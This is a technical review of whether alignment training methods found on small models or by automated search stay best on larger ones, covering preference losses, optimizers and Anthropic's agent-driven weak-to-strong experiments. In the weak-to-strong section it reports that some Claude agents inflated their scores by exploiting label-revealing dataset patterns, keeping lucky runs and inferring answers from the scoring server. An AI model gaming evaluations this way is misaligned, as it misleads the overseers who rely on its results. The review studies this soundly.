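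s(π(chosen)) + λ × g(m(π(chosen)) − m(π(rejected))),

where the first term rewards imitating the chosen behavior, the second compares the two behaviors, and λ balances them. Small neural networks represent s, g and m. The team built these networks so that their output can only increase with their input, which rules out a dip like DiscoPOP's. Evolution strategies then adjusted them over 256 generations, each of which trained 256 robots.

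When the team fixed g to DPO's function and searched only for the other functions, they mostly rediscovered existing losses. Learning g as well brought large gains. With 30% of the preference labels flipped, the best discovered loss earned a reward of 3,417, compared with 1,519 for DPO and 2,049 for plain imitation of the chosen behavior. Most hand-written losses push the model less once it favors the chosen behavior, whereas the discovered ones kept pushing.

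On language models with 7 billion parameters, the losses with a learned g "performed poorly". Alfano and colleagues think these losses had overfitted to the robot task, where the preference data covered most of the situations the robot could meet. Language data is much sparser, so a loss that pushes constantly can push the model too far. The learned functions had also been used only on log-probabilities between −14 and −8, and had irregular shapes outside that range. DiscoPOP's trouble with β has a similar cause, since in both cases the search never tested the part of the function that was later used.

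The team had more success when they used the robot results to guide a new loss, TA-MPO, which they wrote by hand. It begins by imitating chosen answers, gradually switches to comparing pairs, and keeps widening the gap between the two answers after the model ranks them correctly. With the best of the three schedules they tried for the switch, TA-MPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval in all three combinations of model and dataset, by 35.4% to 30.7%, 39.4% to 37.9% and 41.6% to 32.8%. With length control, DPO won the first combination by 31.0% to 29.1%.

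The general idea carried over from the robot task to language models, but the ranking of the schedules did not. The schedule that did best on language models, a late and sudden switch, had been the worst of the three on every version of the robot task. The schedule that did best on the robot task would have lost to DPO in two of the three combinations, and in all three with length control.

### Evolved and random mirror maps

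A discovered objective can perform well even if the search that produced it contributed little. In *Beyond KL Divergence*, Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026) tested the search's contribution by comparing evolved mirror maps with random ones. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with Dr. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They replaced the method's usual KL penalty with one defined by a 380-parameter mirror map.

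The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with the standard deviation over three runs. The models tested on HumanEval had trained only on the other programming set.

| Penalty | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (MBPP) | New programming problems (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 81.2 ± 0.7 | 59.8 ± 0.5 | 62.1 ± 1.4 |
| Hand-designed squared distance | 86.7 ± 0.4 | 60.2 ± 0.3 | 62.1 ± 1.2 |
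| Random mirror map | 85.1 ± 0.5 | 60.1 ± 0.6 | 59.5 ± 1.5 |
| Evolved mirror map | 85.5 ± 0.4 | 60.8 ± 0.2 | 60.7 ± 0.4 |

In mathematics, the random map improved on the KL penalty by 3.9 points and the evolved map by 4.3, but the hand-designed distance beat both. On the new programming problems, both mirror maps did worse than the KL penalty. Yuan and colleagues conclude that random maps are good enough for most uses, though they credit evolution with more consistent results and shorter programs.

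The random map may have succeeded mainly because its penalty was weaker, rather than because of its shape. Its initial parameters were close to zero, and the team multiplied the new penalties by 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for KL. The experiment can't rule out this explanation because every variant they compared included a penalty.

The search was also small for the number of parameters. It used 180 training runs, in 15 rounds of 12 candidates. Each run lasted 100 or 200 steps, while the final models trained for 1,000 steps on programming and 4,000 on mathematics. A longer search on full-length runs might find a map that clearly beats a random one. Yuan and colleagues leave tests on larger models to future work.

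## Does the best alignment loss on a small model stay the best on a larger one?

The searches for preference losses described so far ranked their candidates on one small model or on a simulated robot. If the ranking depends on model size, such a search can choose the wrong loss for a larger model even when its measurements are accurate. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports that a loss called SimPO came last of five methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and first on one with 7 billion.

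### Eight methods on four model sizes

Li trained open language models from the Qwen 2.5 family with eight methods that shared the same code. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The project took about 240 training runs and roughly $700 of computing.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate correct solutions. DPO, IPO and SimPO use pairs of better and worse solutions, while KTO uses single solutions marked good or bad. The reinforcement-learning methods SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO use solutions that the model writes during training.

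Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, designed their loss to work without DPO's reference model:

SimPO loss = log(1 + exp(γ − β × (a_chosen − a_rejected))).

Here a is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to an answer. Averaging keeps the loss from favoring an answer because of its length. With the margin γ, the loss falls below log 2 only when a for the chosen answer exceeds a for the rejected answer by more than γ/β.

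The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. In the first four columns, an answer counts only if the model writes it in the expected format.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
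| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – | – |

Between 1.5B and 7B, the order of the five remaining methods almost reversed, and only IPO and KTO stayed in the same order relative to each other. Li calls this "a complete ranking inversion", which slightly overstates the change, especially since SGRPO, the overall winner at 1.5B, was not run at 7B.

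### How much of the reversal is about size?

For the 3B model, whether training appears to help depends on how the answers are scored. Before training, the model solved 10.7% of the problems under strict matching, which requires the expected format, but 62.9% under flexible matching, which accepts a correct number in any format. Supervised fine-tuning raised the strict score by more than seven points, but in the run for which Li reports both scores, it also lowered the flexible score to 44.3%.

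At 7B, DPO ranks first under flexible matching and SimPO ranks fourth, four points behind. SimPO is the only method at that size that scores higher under strict matching than under flexible matching, which Li takes as a sign of exceptionally good formatting. Another possible explanation is that the model kept writing after a correctly formatted answer, and flexible matching picked up a later number.

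Some of the reordering remains under flexible matching, with supervised fine-tuning falling from first at 1.5B to last at 7B and DPO rising from fourth to first. Supervised fine-tuning may have fallen because the 7B model already solved three quarters of the problems, so imitating the solutions Li supplied could improve it only slightly.

The 7B results also rest on effectively a single run per method. Li found that a bug had fed the data in the same order regardless of the random seed, so runs meant to be independent were often identical. Li fixed the bug and repeated the experiments at 1.5B, with three seeds per method, and partly at 3B, but not at 7B. In the 1.5B repeats, SimPO averaged 38.7%, down from 43.4%. SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B is only two points, and each of those scores has a standard error of about one point from the choice of the 1,319 test problems alone.

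LoRA is another possible confounder. It trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Li used it for every 7B run but trained all the weights in the smaller models. Li also trained the 3B model with LoRA, and supervised fine-tuning scored 18.0% with it and 18.4% without it, while SimPO scored 6.9% both ways. This is mild evidence that LoRA didn't cause the reversal, though it would be stronger if the 3B scores had measured mathematics more than formatting.

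The most serious problem is that Li ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, while Meng and colleagues, who designed it, recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5. To reach the target margin at Li's settings, the chosen answer's average log-probability per token has to exceed the rejected answer's by 5, which makes its tokens about 148 times as likely on average. At β = 2 and γ = 1, which Meng and colleagues used for one of their models, they only have to be about 1.6 times as likely.

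This makes the loss keep pushing almost as hard on pairs the model has already learned. As the chosen answer's lead grows from 0 to 1 per token, the push on that pair should fall from 73% of its maximum to 27%, but with Li's settings it falls only from 62% to 60%. The losses that Alfano and colleagues evolved on a robot also kept pushing on learned pairs, and they did badly on language models.

Model size isn't the only thing that affects SimPO's GSM8K score. Meng and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on general chat preferences, and SimPO lowered the GSM8K score in all four setups. On one Llama 3 model, the GSM8K score fell from 68.7% to 50.7%, while the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 51.7% to 60.7%. Li used SimPO to train on mathematics problems at about the same model size, and the GSM8K score improved.

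The part of Li's result that holds up is narrower than the headline but still useful. A team that had compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO on the 1.5B model would have picked the wrong one for the 7B model, under either scoring method. The advice to prefer SimPO at 7B and above has much weaker support. None of these experiments measured safety.

### Twenty variants of DPO

Li also trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 DPO variants, with five runs each. No variant beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that practitioners "can safely use vanilla DPO".

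The experiment was too small to support that. Li required a p-value below 0.0026 because the experiment involved 19 comparisons. With five runs per loss and scores that typically vary by two points or more between runs, a variant would need a true lead of seven or eight points to pass that test four times out of five. Li estimates that the experiment could detect a lead of one point, which looks far too optimistic.

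ORPO, the top variant, averaged 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%. A four-point gain would matter in practice, and it may be real. ORPO adds an imitation term to its preference loss, and at 1.5B imitation was the strongest method that didn't use reinforcement learning. If the gain comes from that term, it could well shrink or vanish at 7B, where imitation did worst.

### The winner's luck

Noise causes more trouble when a search picks the best of many candidates. Suppose a search tests 100 losses that are all equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. That is about the spread Li found between DPO runs at 1.5B after fixing the bug. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look better than a typical candidate by

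2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 points.

This lead is all luck, so if the researchers retrain the winner with a new seed and test it on new questions, its expected advantage is zero. The lucky lead would be about 0.9 points with 10 candidates and about 1.9 with 1,000.

Real losses aren't all equally good, but the problem remains when the differences are small. Suppose their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The winner will then appear to lead the average by about 1.7 points. The share of that lead that is real is

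0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²) = 20%,

or about 0.3 points. Training each candidate four times halves the error and raises the real share to 50%, at four times the compute. It is usually cheaper to repeat only the few best candidates.

Selection bias is easy to mistake for a failure to transfer. If a loss wins by 1.5 points on the small model and by nothing on the large one, its benefit may have disappeared with scale, or it may have won on the small model only by chance. A fresh run at the small size would distinguish these explanations and take far less compute than the run on the large model. The search behind DiscoPOP tested about 100 losses, so its result is open to this bias.

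Noise can also reverse the ranking of two losses. If one loss is truly better by 0.5 points at both sizes, and each score has an independent standard error of 0.6 points, their measured ranking will differ between the small and the large model about 40% of the time.

### Other comparisons across sizes

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses and tuned each much more carefully, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for every loss on every model. Four are pairwise, like DPO and SimPO, and depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise, and separately push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down.

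On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on chat data, the eight losses were hard to tell apart. On an 8-billion-parameter one, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the pairwise losses won between 19.0% and 21.5% of comparisons and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. If the eight losses were ranked at random, the pairwise ones would take the top four places only 1.4% of the time (1 in 70). The split was the same on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

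Their explanation is that pointwise losses keep adjusting the scores of pairs the model already ranks correctly, which uses up capacity. This matters little for a small model, which can't learn the hard pairs either way, or on a very easy task, where the model has capacity to spare. The difference between losses shows up between these extremes, so tests on a small model can miss a real difference as well as show a false one.

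When properly tuned, SimPO was among the better losses on the 8-billion-parameter model and had the highest Arena-Hard score. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it did not fall clearly behind the other losses the way it did in Li's experiments. The tasks differ, but this adds to the suspicion that Li's settings explain much of SimPO's poor results on small models.

The ranking of losses can change with model size even when each loss is carefully tuned. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) studies losses that use ratings of the answers as well as their preferred order. One of these losses, RDPO, came third on a model with 135 million parameters, roughly tied for first at 360 million, and won clearly at 1.7 billion. The researchers had to retune every method for these models because the best settings could be very different from those at 7 or 8 billion parameters.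 Another of their losses, ML-RDPO, beat DPO at all three sizes, as their theory had predicted.

### Early leaders that finish behind

A ranking can also change as training continues on a single model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this, mostly training 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems. They describe each method by a curve:

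R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the share it solves at the start. A is the value R approaches as compute increases, C_mid is the compute at which R has risen halfway from R₀ to A, and B determines how steeply R rises.

Two hypothetical methods both start at 30% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 52% and gets halfway there in 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 61% but needs 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

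| GPU-hours | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.0% | 36.2% |
| 16,000 | 50.7% | 54.8% |

The second method overtakes the first at about 6,300 GPU-hours. A search that stopped at 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the first method, which leads by almost five points at that stage, and repeating the runs would only increase confidence in that choice.

Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern with batch size, where small batches did better early but ended lower. Allowing the model to write longer solutions also slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. They could often predict the outcome from a curve fitted to the first half of a run, excluding the earliest part. For their largest run, a curve fitted on up to 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the result at 100,000. The ceiling varied by about 0.02 across three repeats of the same recipe, so a smaller difference between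 two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

These curves extrapolate to more compute for one model and one dataset. They don't predict what happens on a larger model, and Khatri and colleagues leave laws that include model size to future work. They did train a much larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Its progress followed a curve of the same form, but they fitted that curve separately.

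That gap matters because computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision made little difference to their finished recipe on the 8-billion-parameter model but helped on the larger one. A team that tested each ingredient at the smaller size could reasonably have dropped the higher precision.

They also chose CISPO as their loss, but a method of the same name collapsed in Li's experiments on small models. A collapse this complete suggests a problem with the settings or the code rather than an effect of model size. Li reports that the method clipped, or cut off, 73% to 85% of its updates.

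### Optimizers whose lead shrinks

Research on optimizers has done more to separate the effects of model size from those of tuning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) compared 11 optimizers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. To match the loss reached by the best optimizers, including Muon, AdamW would need about 1.4 times as much data on the smallest model and 1.1 times as much on the largest.

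Muon still beat AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, but its lead shrank as models grew, and a curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that it would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Lion, an optimizer found by automated search, also did worse relative to AdamW as models grew, although it was never more than 5% slower.

Weak baselines are part of the problem. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for many new optimizers. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in a run, when the learning rate falls, so comparing them halfway through can lead to choosing the wrong one.

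Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the lead doesn't have to shrink. When they used μP to adjust the learning rate and made weight decay inversely proportional to width, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong scaling rules, the advantage quickly vanished. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so slightly poor settings on the large model are enough to eliminate the lead.

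Wen and colleagues adjusted their settings for model size, using formulas fitted to smaller models. But at 1.2 billion parameters, they checked the predicted settings with a full search only for AdamW. If the formula for Muon was a little less accurate, that would explain some of the decline.

Later results mostly suggest that Muon's advantage over AdamW lasts as models grow, with qualifications. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) introduces a version of Muon that holds the size of the weight matrices fixed. This version kept a speed-up of 20% to 30% at 1.2 billion parameters and reached a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion, though the researchers chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in image-generating models at all four sizes from 1.3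 to 15 billion parameters. But Muon's steps take longer, and AdamW reached the intermediate loss levels in less time.

A small advantage can even grow with scale. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a change to Muon's weight decay and finds that about 90% of its apparent gain on small models came from a poorly tuned baseline. The remaining 10% was real, and it rose to 21% as model size increased eightfold. A search that required a large gain on the small model would have rejected the change.

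The choice of score also matters. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two optimizers after fine-tuning instead of at the end of pretraining. AdamW did better once there was enough pretraining data, and larger models reached that point with less data per parameter. A ranking by pretraining loss can therefore stay the same across model sizes and still lead to the wrong choice of optimizer for a model that will go on to alignment training.

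### When a ranking can be extrapolated

The size of the gap between methods at several scales is better evidence than their ranking. Muon won at every size Wen and colleagues tested, but its lead shrank as models grew, which was a reason to doubt that it would win at the next size. Judging by Khatri and colleagues' curves, a method that is currently behind can still be the better choice. Two model sizes aren't enough to tell a steadily closing gap from noise, so a useful forecast needs at least three, with repeated runs at each.

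Each method also needs good settings at each model size, either from fresh tuning or from a tested scaling rule. Optimizers have such rules, but there is no established rule for how β or γ in preference losses should change with model size, so for now they usually have to be retuned. Without retuning, a comparison across sizes partly measures how well the small model's settings suit the large one.

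Even a good forecast shouldn't be extended far beyond the compute it was fitted on. Khatri and colleagues checked theirs at two to three times that compute, which is much less than the jump from a 1-billion-parameter model to one hundreds of times larger. A search that tests its finalists at sizes in between, as the one behind Lion did, should keep some that are slightly behind, since one of them may be the best at the largest size.

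A ranking of losses is most trustworthy when it also has an explanation that doesn't depend on model size. In any model, pointwise losses keep adjusting what pairwise losses leave alone, although how much this matters varies. The difference between the two types appeared in two model families, and on mathematics problems the pairwise losses also matched or beat the pointwise ones at both 7 and 14 billion parameters. There is no comparable reason to expect SimPO to beat DPO by two points on GSM8K.

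Li's results at four model sizes can't support a fitted curve even for mathematics, because the answer format distorts the 3B scores and the 7B runs used a different training method. A curve for honesty or harmlessness would need a test that measures the same thing in a small model as in a much more capable one, and we still lack one.

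## An automated search for weak-to-strong training that did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4

None of the searches for preference losses included a test of the winning loss on a production model. In April 2026, Anthropic did test a different kind of training method on one, Claude Sonnet 4. AI agents had discovered the method on a model with 4 billion parameters, where it worked well, but it brought no measurable benefit on Sonnet 4.

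### Learning from a weaker teacher

The agents were working on a problem that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had posed at OpenAI. People can check much of what today's models write, but they may not be able to check a million lines of complicated code from a future model, so their feedback on it would contain mistakes. To study this situation in advance, Burns and colleagues replaced the human with a small language model and measured how well it could supervise a much larger one. This is called weak-to-strong supervision, and an experiment involves three models:

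1. The weak teacher is a small model that learns a task from correct labels. It then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. The strong student is a larger model that trains on the teacher's labels.
3. The ceiling is another copy of the larger model that trains on correct labels.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the ceiling 80% and the student 75%. The PGR is then 15/20 = 0.75. A student that copied all its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would score 0, and one that did worse than its teacher would score below 0.

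A student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot in pretraining. If it already represents which of two answers is more helpful, it may learn to fit the labels more easily by using that representation than by learning the teacher's particular mistakes. Too much training can undo the advantage. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, Burns and colleagues often saw its accuracy rise and then fall within the first pass through the data, because it had started to copy the teacher's errors. The training loss doesn't show this decline, since copying the errors lowers the loss.

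When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, plain training on the weak labels typically recovered about half the gap. It usually recovered only about 10% on the task of predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, which Anthropic's agents also worked on.

Burns and colleagues also found a method whose benefit depended heavily on model size. They added a term to the loss that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With smaller students, the added term did slightly worse than plain training. With the largest student and the weakest teacher, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later tried the same term with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. The term beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically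 significant.

### Nine agents against two researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes Anthropic's experiment in technical detail. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student a Qwen model with 4 billion, small enough that each training run took less than two hours. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each with its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and shared their findings and code. They never saw the correct labels, but they could send their students' predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned the PGR.

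Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison favors the agents. The researchers only tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working time. The agents also had unlimited access to the score, so the test set served as a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. This probably inflated the 0.97.

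The technical post describes five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | How it works | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution | Finds a pattern in the student's activations that separates better answers from worse ones without labels, then trains the student to give the same verdict in whichever order the answers appear | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Corrects the teacher's labels using the student's own judgment | 0.78 |
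| Overlap density | Trains on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student groups similar examples | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains first on the labels the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels that the student learns least from | 0.62 |

The curriculum's score is surprisingly high. None of the methods the researchers had tuned, including training on confident labels alone, scored above 0.23. The curriculum adds a second phase with the remaining labels and scores nearly three times as high. The second phase may be that valuable, but the agents also had many more chances than the researchers to adjust details and see the score.

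Some agents raised their scores without getting any better at weak-to-strong training. They exploited patterns in the datasets that revealed the labels, kept the luckiest of many repeated runs, or used the server's replies to work out correct answers. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

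### From chat to mathematics and code

The team searched only on the chat task because the mathematics and coding tasks had too many shortcuts of this kind, which left those two tasks available to test transfer. In both, the student had to judge whether a given solution was correct. Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat task and retuned their settings without adding or removing components.

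The winning method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still about twice the best result from the methods the researchers had tuned. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It relied on the student's zero-shot predictions (the student's answers before any training on the task), which were much weaker for code.

The 0.94 on mathematics is in one way more convincing than the 0.97, because the agents had not searched on that dataset and so could not have fitted the method to it. Each task also had a second test set with different or harder questions. This is a more usual check but a weaker one, because methods that exploited dataset patterns in mathematics and coding did well on those test sets too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing discovered methods on entirely new datasets.

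None of this tests the effect of model size, because the teacher and student stayed the same. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against correct labels many times, but they were more careful and kept their largest model (GPT-4) and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

### The method tried on Claude Sonnet 4

For the production test, Wen and colleagues chose the EM posterior method. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical technique that alternates between estimating hidden quantities, here the correct labels, and refitting a model to those estimates. The method works like this:

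1. Before any training, the student sees each pair of answers and has to reply A or B. The margin is the log-probability of A minus that of B. The method repeats the question with several wordings and with the answers in both orders, so three wordings give six margins.
2. For each pair, the method records the teacher's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether they point the same way as the teacher's label.
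3. It fits a model of the teacher's mistakes, which estimates from these four quantities how likely the teacher is to choose A when A is really better, and when B is. The fit uses only the teacher's labels.
4. It combines the teacher's label with the student's margins by Bayes' rule, giving a corrected probability for each answer. It then sharpens the probabilities where the evidence is clear and softens them where it is not.
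5. The student trains on the corrected labels. Its new predictions replace the original margins, and the method re-estimates the teacher's mistakes and corrects the labels again. It does this twice.

The finished student then works alone, without the teacher or the model of its mistakes.

A hypothetical pair shows what the fourth step requires. Suppose the teacher prefers B, and the method estimates that on pairs like this one the teacher is right 70% of the time. If the student's margins give A a probability of 90%, Bayes' rule gives

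P(A is better) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%,

and the label changes from B to A. If the margins give A only 55%, the same calculation yields 34%, and the label stays at B. The student can overrule this teacher only when its margins give A more than 70%. A student whose margins are all close to zero corrects almost nothing, and the method becomes little more than plain training on the teacher's labels.

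Wen and colleagues report that roughly this happened on Claude Sonnet 4. They used Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about the helpfulness of chat answers. The best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model's margins on the production comparisons were too weak to correct many labels.

It is hard to say how much of the original benefit disappeared, because the 0.5 points are not a PGR. Converting them requires the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, which Wen and colleagues do not give. A gain of 0.5 points would add 0.025 to the PGR if the gap were 20 points, as in the earlier example, but 0.25 if it were 2 points.

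Anthropic's two accounts also differ on which method this was. The announcement calls it the agents' "most effective method", which would be the one that scored 0.97. The technical post calls it one of the top-performing ideas and gives its small-model score as 0.78. The post is probably right, because it names the method and its explanation of the failure fits how that method works.

This matters because most readers will have seen the announcement's version. The Decoder's news report *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes a near-perfect method whose effect vanished in production. If the technical post is right, the method tested in production was a weaker one, and nobody knows how the near-perfect method would perform on Claude Sonnet 4.

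### Poor elicitation or a poor fit?

Wen and colleagues suspect "an elicitation failure on our part", meaning that the base model could judge the answers but they did not find a good way to get it to do so. They only had it choose between A and B with a single token, without reasoning first, and did not compare the probabilities it assigned to the full answers.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), supports this. They found that asking base models questions directly often worked no better than guessing, even with a carefully optimized prompt. They then searched for a set of labels in which no two contradicted each other and the model could predict each one from all the others. On two of their three tasks, judging mathematical solutions and spotting common misconceptions, training on these labels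 worked as well as training on correct ones.

They also used a version of this method on the base model of Claude Sonnet 4 to label 5,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train a reward model and then a chat assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The base model therefore had usable information about which answers are better, and single-token choices may have been a poor way to extract it.

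This doesn't prove that the EM posterior method would have worked with better margins. If the base model can label pairs about as well as people can, a weak teacher's labels add little, and so does correcting them. Better elicitation also can't supply information the model lacks. When the same researchers tested an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, their method did no better than guessing, because the preference was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems.

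The rival explanation is that the method was fitted to the models and data the agents used to find it. Anthropic acknowledges that its agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given. The coding result supports this explanation, because the method that failed there also relied on zero-shot predictions, and it failed even though the model had not changed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, reports the Sonnet 4 test under the label "Doesn't generalize", but still sees the study as a very early sign that AI research can be automated. Those two views are compatible, because the agents were clearly good at finding methods for the setting they were given, whether or not the methods worked elsewhere.

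Model size alone probably doesn't explain the failure. Burns and colleagues found that zero-shot predictions improved drastically as models grew, and Wen and colleagues warn that methods that rely on these predictions might fail on small models. Here such a method worked on the small model and failed on the large one. The production data may explain the failure. For example, if it mostly compares answers of similar quality, the margins would be small for any model. The test changed the model, the dataset and the training system at once, so it can't separate their effects. Running the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the public chat data would help, as would running it on the small models with the production data.

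The two explanations also overlap, because the method needs informative margins and the team did not manage to get them from Claude Sonnet 4. Whether the method failed to transfer or was tested badly depends on whether the single-token question is part of the method or a replaceable detail. Given the evidence from the earlier study, poor elicitation was probably part of the problem. But if people have to redesign a method's main input for each new model, the method is much less portable than a learning rate adjusted by μP.

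The failure suggests a quick check to run before committing to a production run. The margins come from the base model before any training, so a team could compare them with a few hundred correct labels to see whether they are informative. The coordinate check for μP similarly tests the condition the method depends on instead of its final result. The other methods depend on different conditions. The curriculum, for instance, uses only the teacher's confidence, so it would have been a useful second method to try on Claude Sonnet 4.

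Testing only the selected methods on a larger model does not recover good methods that the search rejected. Wen and colleagues report that methods based on reinforcement learning, or on learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. The confidence term that Burns and colleagues tested shows that this can happen. The agents might therefore have found better methods for Claude Sonnet 4 by searching on a larger model, although each trial would have taken more compute.

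Anthropic suggests letting agents test their ideas on several domains and datasets during the search. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, scored each method on several benchmarks, and their winning methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

### The correct labels revealed the failure

The benefit did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4, and Wen and colleagues could tell because they had held-out comparisons with known preferences.

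Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish between knowing that the search for an alignment method has failed and wrongly believing that it has succeeded. They worry most about this false confidence, which they think automated research could produce even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The Sonnet 4 test did not lead to false confidence, since Anthropic found that the method had not helped and reported this.

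But weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks where nobody has correct labels. On such a task, researchers could not train the ceiling model or calculate a PGR. They would see training finish normally and the student disagree with its teacher on some examples, but they could not tell whether those disagreements were corrections or new mistakes. EleutherAI similarly concluded from its experiments that even when a student generalizes in the right way, someone still has to verify it with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

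Without correct labels, the search would also lose its scores. The EM posterior method trains without these labels, but the server needed them for every score it returned to the agents. People or other models would have to judge which methods look sound instead. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimizing for human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents found ways to game the score that none of the researchers had predicted, even though the score was objective and the researchers could inspect the code.

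On a task like this one, even correct labels only record which chat answer someone considered better, so a PGR of 1 means only that the student predicts those preferences as well as a model trained on them directly. If the people who made the comparisons tended to prefer flattering answers, a student that learned the same preference could still reach a PGR of 1.

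## Automated fixes for ten alignment failures, tested on models up to 4.7 times larger

In August 2026, four months after the weak-to-strong experiment, Anthropic published a second study of AI agents doing alignment research. This time, the training recipes that the agents found on small models also worked on larger ones. The study is the strongest direct evidence that alignment training found by automated search can transfer across model sizes. However, the larger models were only up to 4.7 times larger, and a recipe counted as a success if it made the larger model safer than it was without any extra training.

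### How the search worked

Chen and colleagues studied ten common failures separately. For each one, they chose an open chat model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating four steps:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the scores of methods tried so far, then writes a short paper proposing a new method.
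2. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects any method that trains on benchmark data or copies the answers of a stronger model.
3. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on three to five public benchmarks for that failure. The agents know the names of the benchmarks but never see the test questions.

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the distance to a perfect score the training has covered:

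gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

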